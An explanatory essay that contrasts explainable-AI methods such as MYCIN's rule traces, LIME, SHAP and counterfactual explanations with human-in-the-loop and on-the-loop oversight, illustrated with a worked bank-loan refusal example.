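# Explainable AI compared with human-in-the-loop oversight

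## Opaque models and two ways of dealing with them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why a computer model gave the output it did. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can approve, change or stop a model's output. Organisations turn to both largely because they want to use models whose workings nobody can follow, and want some protection against the models' mistakes. An explanation adds to what a person knows about an output, while oversight gives a person power over it, even if they know almost nothing about how the model produced it.

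### What a trained model is

In machine learning, a model is a calculation that takes in data and returns an output, such as a label, a score or a passage of text. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, but training sets its many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the calculation on many past examples, compares the outputs with the recorded answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

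For example, a bank might train a model on its past loans, both repaid and defaulted, and use it to assess new applicants. If the model rejects an applicant with a low income and high debt, a loan officer may or may not review the decision before the bank notifies her, depending on the bank's procedures.

If the model were a simple scorecard, anyone could see how it reached its decision. Suppose it gave one point for every thousand of yearly income, subtracted two points for every thousand of debt, and refused everyone who scored below zero. An applicant with an income of 20 thousand and debts of 15 thousand would score 20 − 30 = −10. The full explanation for her refusal would be that her debts subtracted more points than her income added.

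A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, also does only arithmetic. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in a common design replaces a negative total with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, one unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The next layer does the same to the results. Everything on the applicant's form, including her income and debt, therefore enters hundreds of sums, with a different weight in each, and the later layers mix those sums again. An engineer at the bank could print every weight and every intermediate total for this application and still be unable to tell the applicant why it was rejected.

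A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. The usual term, "black box", suggests a sealed container, but Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, pointed out in 2023 that anyone with the file can examine every bit of the model. He prefers the term "epistemic opacity" because what people lack is understanding. He adds that understanding always depends on who is looking. For example, a model that an auditor can follow may be opaque to a loan officer.

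Secrecy is a separate obstacle from opacity, though people often confuse the two. A company that offers its model only through an online service keeps the parameters secret, and disclosing them would not make the model less opaque. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) argues that even with access to a large language model's hundreds of billions of parameters, most people could not make sense of the raw values until someone visualized or summarized them. Ehsan and Riedl ask how learning what makes neuron 2142 activate would help a student who uses ChatGPT for homework. It probably would not. But their argument is mostly about lay users, and it does not settle how much specialists with better tools could understand.

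Opacity matters partly because a model can score well on tests for bad reasons. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes a well-known case in which an image classifier appeared to perform well but recognized horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse pictures happened to carry. The bank has the same worry. Its model may refuse the right people on the old data because of some accident in how the branches kept their records, and reading the parameters will not make that plain.

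### Two questions about one refusal

When a model rejects an applicant, she can ask why it did so and who can change the decision. Explainable AI addresses the first question, and human-in-the-loop oversight addresses the second. Most of the confusion between the fields comes from treating an answer to one question as if it also answered the other.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller took this definition from philosophy and criticized explainable AI research for relying mostly on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. On the account he adopts, a why-question contains a yes-or-no question and assumes the answer is yes. For example, "Why did the model refuse her?" assumes that the model did refuse her. An explanation therefore takes the model's output as given. It can give the applicant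 grounds for a complaint, but providing one does not involve reviewing the decision.

Miller's second point is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil, even when they don't state the foil. In his example, a person asks a program why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The person then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. The number of legs can't explain why the program didn't choose "octopus". The reason is that the program classifies only arthropods, so "octopus" was never a possible output.

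In the loan case, too, the explanation depends on what the refusal is compared with. The model may have refused her instead of approving her because her debt was high for her income. It accepted her brother, who earns the same, perhaps because he owes less. But studying the weights can't explain why she was refused instead of being offered an interview with a loan officer if the bank built a process with only two outcomes, approval and refusal. The reason is then a decision that managers made about the process, so explaining the refusal also involves the question of oversight.

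Oversight means, roughly, that a person stands between the model and its consequences and can do something about them. Whether the bank has it depends more on the bank than on the model: who sees the file, whether they see it before or after the letter goes out, and whether they have the authority to overturn the result. The officer may see the file in time and have that authority without knowing why the model refused. The applicant may also receive a careful list of reasons from a bank where nobody can act on her reply.

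### When programs could list their rules

The "why" was much easier to answer in the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford University built a program called MYCIN to advise physicians on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning that it worked from rules they had collected from human specialists. Under rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted at 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

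The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was considering, written in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting, the group realised that a physician might find the same rule useful in English. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

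Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN's explanations worked. During a consultation, MYCIN stored a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether each rule had succeeded. In their sample session, the program asks whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is testing, by which an infection from outside the hospital would point to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves one goal up the tree, to the identity of the organism, while typing HOW moves down to the grounds for an earlier finding. When the physician asks how the program established that the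 organism is gram-negative, it answers "You said so" and cites the question the physician answered.

This was possible because the program printed the same rules it had run, so nobody had to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. Its builders still found the explanations inadequate. MYCIN could show that it had used a rule, but it had no record of why the rule held, meaning the medical mechanism that linked the rule's condition to its conclusion. This was a serious gap for students, who did not already know the rules. The program also misinterpreted people's questions, because a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the person already knew.

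MYCIN only gave advice, so physicians could always reject its conclusions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives this as a reason to provide explanations, since physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do and must therefore understand a recommendation before acting on it. The same chapter reports that good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation system in a survey of 200 physicians. Explanation and human control developed together here, which may be one reason people later assumed that one always comes with the other.

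### Losing the rules, and DARPA's attempt to get explanations back

Machine learning systems don't follow a list of written rules. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, contrasts early AI systems, which could provide a trace of their inference steps, with newer techniques that build their own internal representations. The older systems proved too brittle for real-world complexity. The newer ones perform far better but are opaque. Gunning and Aha think the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate this with a graph they label notional, which shows the relationship they expect rather than measured data.

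According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, and it caught on among researchers after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the subject. DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It began with eleven teams building explainable systems, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. The programme defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

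In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at the briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed questions that a user might have, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?" He had in mind a user with a decision to make, such as an analyst choosing which of a system's findings to pursue or an operator choosing which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. He took that person's authority for granted. He was also more cautious about correction than about anything else on the list. He put "(perhaps)" after the aim of conveying how to fix the system's mistakes, and he placed correctability under "Extra Credit" in his scheme for evaluating explanations. The programme put most of its effort into what the user would understand, and less into what the user could then do about a bad output.

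Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, who formed one of DARPA's teams, concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people invent "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these models are often hard to break.

### The people who watched the machines

Engineers and psychologists had meanwhile been studying the other question for decades, mostly without reference to explanation. Their field, human factors, is the study of how people work with machinery, and its researchers have long worried about what happens to operators once a control system does most of their job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves operators to monitor whether the system is working correctly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the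 operator, often with little support.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates another of her ironies, that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. The bank's loan officer is in this position if the bank bought the model because it predicted defaults better than its officers did.

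None of this depends on opacity. A person watching a fully documented control system may still be bored, out of practice or too late to intervene. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, told a human factors panel that adding an explanation module to the Boeing 737 Max 8 would not have prevented its crashes, which he blamed on methods of design, certification and training (Clancey, 2019). He didn't support the remark with an analysis of the accidents, but it carries some weight because he had spent much of his career on explanation and had reason to think well of it.

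The terms used in explainable AI tend to hide this division. The field is sometimes defined as giving people "intellectual oversight" of algorithms. Héder uses that phrase for what the builders of old rule-based systems had, because they could see exactly how those systems worked, and he uses "intellectual control" for the ability to predict how a model will respond to an imagined input. Both phrases describe what a person knows about a model. An outside auditor who had worked out exactly how the bank's model treats debt would have full intellectual oversight of it, but the applicant would still have no loan until someone with the authority to reopen her file did so.

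## What an explanation tells you about a model

Few people ever learn as much about a model as that auditor. Most receive a short explanation of a single output, and researchers have several quite different ways of producing one. What each kind of explanation reveals is easiest to see on models the reader already understands. Suppose the bank is choosing between two models that look only at whether an applicant has a low income and whether she has high debt. Model A refuses anyone with either, while Model B refuses only people with both. The applicant has both, so both models refuse her, but by different rules.

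### Models that people can read

A and B are readable models, meaning that a person can work out from the rule what the model would do with any application. Scorecards are readable too, and so are short decision trees, which sort a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. Engineers get a readable model by restricting training to a form that people can follow, so explaining the model takes no extra work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

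A printed rule covers every applicant, including future ones. Like MYCIN's rules, it doesn't include its justification, so someone who reads rule A still doesn't know whether high debt predicts default.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, who write on law and ethics, praise readable models where engineers can develop them, but note that this is difficult to do for text and images. Some researchers would still allow only readable models in high-stakes decisions.

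The other methods are for models that nobody can read. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate step produces the explanation after the model has given its output. Many only need to send inputs to the model and record its outputs. Suppose the bank makes its model available only through an online service, and an analyst who doesn't know whether it is A or B has to explain the refusal.

### A simple model fitted around one case

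Feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the model's output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, does this by fitting a readable model to the opaque one near a single input. "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model.

If the input is a message, the program makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs each copy through the opaque model and records the outputs. It then finds a weighted sum over a few of the words that approximates those outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For an image, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

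In symbols, LIME solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, f is the opaque model, and g is a candidate from a family G of readable models, such as weighted sums. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by counting its non-zero weights. "Argmin" means choosing the g that makes the total smallest, and ξ(x) is that choice. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues define L as

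L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy is z, and z′ is the list of which parts it kept. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) sets how much a copy counts. D is its distance from the original, and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. With a large σ, distant copies still have influence.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, a figure that would not have raised suspicion on its own. But for one post, LIME put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

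A LIME explanation approximates how the model behaves near one input, using a weighted sum of chosen parts of that input. It does not describe how the model behaves on inputs further away. It also cannot capture anything that those parts cannot represent. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image. And if the opaque model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well.

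The applicant's form has only four possible versions: both faults, low income alone, high debt alone, and neither. If the analyst counts all four equally, the best-fitting sum gives each fault a weight of 0.5 under either model, and the two sums differ only in their constant term. If the analyst makes σ so small that the faultless form, which is least like the applicant's, stops counting, both weights fall to 0 under model A and rise to 1 under model B. Zero is correct in the narrow sense that repairing either fault alone would not change model A's output, but it would be a strange answer to give someone whose refusal rested entirely on those two faults.

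### Saliency maps

For images, feature attribution often takes the form of a saliency map, a version of the picture in which the brightest spots mark the pixels that mattered most. The basic method calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the score for a label, such as "horse", would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly. It does this by working backwards through the network's layers, so it needs access to the parameters. It then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

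The map shows where the network is sensitive. A bright patch over the copyright watermark would have revealed that the horse classifier described earlier relied on it. An analyst learns much less from a bright patch over a horse's head, because it doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the ears or the texture of the coat.

Sensitivity to tiny changes can also be a poor guide to the effect of large ones. If a bank refuses everyone who earns less than £40,000, one more pound makes no difference to an applicant on £30,000. The gradient of the decision with respect to her income is zero, even though her income is the whole reason for the refusal. Integrated gradients, which *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists among the popular local techniques, accounts for larger changes by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one.

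### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, a tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. SHAP starts from a reference case and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in output. Because each feature's credit depends on the order of the switches, SHAP averages the credit over every possible order.

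For feature i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features in it. S is a set of features that have already entered, and the sum runs over every such set that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values, so the last bracket is the change in output when i enters. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, the number of ways to order that many things, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

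Shapley values are popular partly because they are provably the only way to divide credit for a model's output among its features that satisfies four properties together. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists these properties. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. Features that play the same role get equal shares. A feature that never changes the output gets a share of zero. If two models are added together, a feature's share in the combined model is the sum of its shares in the two models.

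But most models can't run on a form with missing fields, so someone has to decide what v(S) means. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fills the missing fields from one chosen reference case. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) mentions its use in explaining adverse credit decisions, and the method suits the two loan models well. If the reference is an applicant with neither fault, and the output is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, both models start from 0 because both approve the reference applicant.

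| Model | Order of entry | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income, then debt | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| A | debt, then income | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| A | average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | income, then debt | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | debt, then income | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B | average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A refuses an applicant who has either fault, so the whole refusal is attributed to whichever fault is added first. Model B refuses only an applicant who has both, so the whole refusal is attributed to the fault added second. Averaging over the two orders in which the faults can be added gives the applicant the same pair of numbers for both models. She might spend two years paying off her debt because of those numbers, after which model B would approve her but model A would refuse her again.

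Some collisions of this kind are unavoidable, since two numbers can't summarise every possible rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) acknowledges this and proves a stronger result about methods whose shares add up in the way just described, such as Shapley values. If the models are flexible enough, two of them can receive the same attribution for an input even though, near that input, one model's score rises with a feature and the other's falls. Anyone who had only the attribution could do no better than guess whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score.

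An explanation could distinguish the two loan models by also including values for pairs of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the Shapley value to pairs, measuring how much the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the loan models, this is v(both) − v(income) − v(debt) + v(neither), which comes to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under model A and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under model B. The minus sign shows that the faults are redundant, and the plus sign shows that they work only in combination. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) confirms that individual Shapley values cannot show either. However, adding pairs makes the explanation longer. A form with 20 fields has 190 pairs, and few applicants would want to read them.

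The choice of reference matters as much as the formula. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP compares the model's output with its average output instead of its output for one faultless applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes, half have high debts, and the two are unrelated. Model A then refuses three quarters of applicants and model B one quarter. Each of the applicant's two faults gets a share of 0.125 under model A and 0.375 under model B. The shares now differ, mainly because refusal is more common under model A, but she still can't tell from them whether she has to fix both faults.

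*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) puts this in terms of Miller's contrastive questions. SHAP explains why the model gave this output instead of its average output, but there may be no real case with the average output. For example, if a model refuses three-quarters of loan applicants and approves the rest, its average output is a decision that no applicant receives. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the reference deliberately, since that choice determines which question the explanation answers.

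Changing the reference group can reverse the sign of a feature's share of the score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score is x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the share of her x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the share is −16 + 28 = +12. The model and the person are the same in both cases, and raising x₂ would still lower her score.

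*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a harder case. Its example model has two features that can each be 0 or 1. When the first is 1, the output is always 1. When the first is 0, the output is −½ if the second is 0 and 1½ if the second is 1. For an input where both are 1, the first feature alone determines the output, yet its SHAP score is 0. Adding it first raises the expected output from ¾ to 1, while adding it second lowers the expected output from 1¼ to 1, and the two changes cancel. The second feature has no effect as long as the first is 1, but it scores 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues consider this a flaw in SHAP's choice of v and propose a different one. The scores could also be considered correct measures of average changes in output, which hardly anyone means to ask about.

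Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same reference. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 for both. Shapley values split the output of 1 equally, because neither number affects the output while the other is 0. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the straight path from the reference to the inputs. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) reports that the inventors of integrated gradients thought the preference between the two answers was subjective, and it warns against assuming that only one can be right.

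In practice, SHAP estimates its averages from a sample of cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that runs with different samples can produce different explanations of the same output. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning because so many versions of the Shapley value are in use and their results differ so much.

### Counterfactual explanations

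Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that local approximations like LIME's would help a lay person. They proposed telling people which changes to the input would have changed the output. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

To find such a change, a computer leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered input x′ that solves

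min over x′, max over λ of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term is the gap between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′. The second is the distance d between the original input x and the altered one. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the computer raises it until the output comes close enough. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

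The two loan models produce different counterfactual explanations. Under model A, the applicant learns that the bank would have approved her if her income had not been low and her debt had not been high. Under model B, she gets two explanations, one about income and one about debt, because either change would have been enough.

Létoffé and colleagues define the two kinds of explanation symmetrically. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while the others stay fixed. Neither may include an unnecessary feature. Under model A, low income alone is a sufficient explanation of her refusal, and so is high debt alone, while the only contrastive explanation contains both. Under model B, each alone is a contrastive explanation,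 and the only sufficient explanation contains both. The Shapley values in the table obscure this distinction.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the difference matters outside toy examples, using data about income and credit. They took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and checked how often changing just one of them could reverse the output. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, the success rate for the top features never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Changing only the features outside the top three worked almost every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because 17 features offer more possible changes than one. Still, an applicant shouldn't assume that the feature ranked most important is the one to change first.

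The advice depends on how distance is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of 8.4 for one student whose actual average was 2.7. After they adjusted for how widely each feature varies, it returned an average of 2.9 and a much better exam score.

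The search also changed the race of the black students in the sample to white, which proved that the network was using race. But a counterfactual explanation that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the facts that the output depended on.

A single counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it if it names something she can't change when an easier route exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several, but *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) points out that there can be arbitrarily many, so someone has to choose which to give. Each counterfactual also holds all the other features constant, though in practice changing one may change others. A better-paid job would raise the applicant's income, but it would also reset her years with the same employer, which the bank's real model may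 count.

### Similar cases, and the model's own words

An output can also be explained by showing similar cases. The simplest method compares the application with those in the training data and returns the closest matches, along with their outcomes. Another method, which takes more computation, estimates how the output would have changed if the model had been trained without a given past case, and returns the cases with the most influence. Either way, the applicant learns that the model treats her like these people, but not which similarities affected the output.

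Three earlier applicants with low incomes and high debts would fit models A and B equally well. The applicant's brother is a more informative example. His income is as low as hers, and model A would have refused him for it, so the bank's approval of him rules out model A. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* considers examples and counterfactuals more intuitive than other methods for the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions. That is plausible, but a real form has dozens of fields, and the applicant would have to work out which of the differences between her and her brother mattered.

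A large language model can also answer why-questions in words. If the bank used one to assess applications, the applicant could type her question and get a fluent paragraph about her debt. The model would generate this answer as it generates any other text, piece by piece from the conversation so far. The answer could be a reason, a comparison with her brother or a piece of advice, which makes this the most flexible kind of explanation.

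But unlike a LIME weight, the paragraph doesn't come from measuring the model. If it states that the bank would have approved her with less debt, an analyst can test that by resubmitting the form with a lower figure. The way the model produced the claim doesn't guarantee that it will pass the test. Chain of thought, the reasoning that some language models write before they answer, differs because it can affect the answer.

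### Which question, and how much of the model

Under model A, the applicant could receive three different explanations, all accurate. Shapley values, which divide up the difference between her and a reference case, assign 0.5 to each of her two faults. LIME with a narrow width, which describes the effect of small changes to her form, assigns them nothing. The counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have been enough, is that she must repair both. Each answers a different why-question, so her refusal has no single explanation, and a bank that promises applicants an explanation has not promised anything definite until it specifies which kind.

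Researchers have drawn up lists of these questions. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change and a global pattern. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) includes a question that applicants rarely think to ask, which is what they could change without affecting the outcome. An applicant the bank has just approved might well want to know this before taking out another credit card.

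On complicated data, an analyst's conclusion can depend on which question they ask about the model. Mothilal and colleagues compared explanation methods on a model that used over 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. A counterfactual method ranked the triage features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features. An analyst might have started an inquiry into discrimination after running only SHAP, but seen nothing unusual after running only LIME.

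Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. A readable model provides both. The post hoc methods described above are local, but analysts can combine their explanations into a rough global picture. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of representative cases and explain each, while Mothilal and colleagues average the scores over many inputs.

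Global explanations and explanations of individual decisions cannot replace each other. A past bankruptcy may rank very low in a global ranking of features because so few applicants have one, yet still decide the outcome for those who do. Conversely, Wachter and colleagues expect statistical analysis of many decisions to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual ones.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

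Explaining a decision means showing what produced it, which is different from justifying it with good reasons. Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant a loan because of a branch code that happened to be associated with bad loans in the old records. An accurate explanation would name the branch code and make the refusal look indefensible. A loan officer might still defend the refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, even if they had no effect on the model's output.

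Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. This criticism fits the loan officer's defence, but it may be too harsh on LIME and SHAP, which do run the model and record how it responds.

Some writers think people really want justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than showing them the algorithm's inner workings. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, calls for "justifiable AI", which can show that its decisions fit a society's rules and norms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation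 and justification in partial view AI models* suggests that doctors and patients often want to know that a model has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably. It treats knowing this as knowing that the model's decisions are justified.

Good test results justify using a model in general, but they are weaker support for any one decision. The newsgroup classifier, for example, was right 94% of the time while relying on words like "Posting". An applicant contesting a refusal needs to argue about her own case, and she can't object to the branch code until someone tells her that the model used it.

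## What human oversight requires

Even if someone tells the applicant about the branch code, a letter of objection to the bank will achieve something only if a person there can still change the outcome, and knows and cares enough to do it. People describe such a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or exercising "human oversight", often as if these phrases meant the same thing.

### Gates and switches

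Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role in producing a decision. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can stop or change them, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

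If the bank's loan officer goes home sick, what happens to the day's refusal letters shows which role he has. If the letters wait until he returns, he is in the loop. If they go out as usual, he is at most on the loop, and only if he can stop a letter when he is at work.

Baum and Laux think a person's role under mandatory approval differs in kind from their role under a veto. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the veto is just one more step towards machine authority. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. Both arrangements produce the same letters when the officer reads every file carefully, but if he does nothing, mandatory approval produces no letters and the veto produces all of them, including the wrong ones.

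An officer who clicks "approve" without looking is still in the loop, because each letter needs his click. An officer with a veto who reads a file and finds no fault has not caused the letter, but he would have stopped it if he had found one. Baum and Laux think that much of effective oversight is this kind of watching.

A judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending is also in the loop, since the score doesn't sentence anyone. That remains true of a judge who follows the score every time, so the label is little guide to how much the judge's own thinking matters. Baum and Laux address this by separately distinguishing people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who form it through the system. Their judge is in the first group, and weighs the score against an independent reading of the case. A clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in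 intensive care may be in the second, having learned to identify danger the way the model does. She can still override the système, but she is no longer much of an independent check on it.

The same person can have different roles in different parts of a process. In another of their examples, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She can control the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

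### Who counts as an overseer

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a process, and to intervene if necessary, to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that oversight is an on-the-loop role, because someone acting as an overseer watches the process from outside and isn't needed for every decision.

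Many people use the words differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "human in the loop" as a common approach to oversight that includes validating outputs and making decisions. On this usage, an officer who has to approve each refusal is overseeing the model. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer doesn't obviously exclude him either, since he may be well prepared, read every file and intervene by withholding his signature. They answer that he has two roles, as part of the process when he signs and as its overseer when he checks.

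At that point the disagreement is mostly about words. But their wording is more practical because it prevents a bank from offering signatures as proof of oversight. They also consider the double role a hazard, because someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to question it.

Machine learning researchers use "human in the loop" in yet another way. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems in which the AI controls the decision and people guide it, typically by labelling training data or giving advice. They use "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides with the AI's help. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury and the system warns that the patient is diabetic. Baum and Laux would call this physician the human in the loop. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" might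 therefore mean the officer who signs each letter, or a contractor who once labelled loan files to train the system.

### Four conditions, and 72 seconds

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats risk reduction as the purpose of oversight. An overseer can reduce risk reliably only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert the risk, and the overseer knows the action is needed, is able to carry it out and wants to.

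The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The loan officer has it if he can reverse a refusal or hold back a letter, but not if his "override" button sends a note that nobody at the bank acts on. Sterz and colleagues would call that button a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The officer needs some idea of which information the model uses, where it tends to go wrong, what is in the applicant's file, and what will happen if he overrides the refusal. Whether an explanation of the refusal would give him the knowledge he lacks is a separate question.

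Self-control means the overseer can decide on an action and follow it through. Drunk or badly sleep-deprived people may lack it, and so may healthy people in badly designed jobs. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person can't stay focused.

Finally, the officer needs fitting intentions. He has to want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. If the bank pays him a bonus for every file he closes, he could meet the other three conditions and still approve refusals he knows are wrong.

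Sterz and colleagues note that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A bank therefore can't fairly blame an officer for missing an error it never gave him the means to catch. In practice, such people often do get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls them "moral crumple zones" because they protect the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

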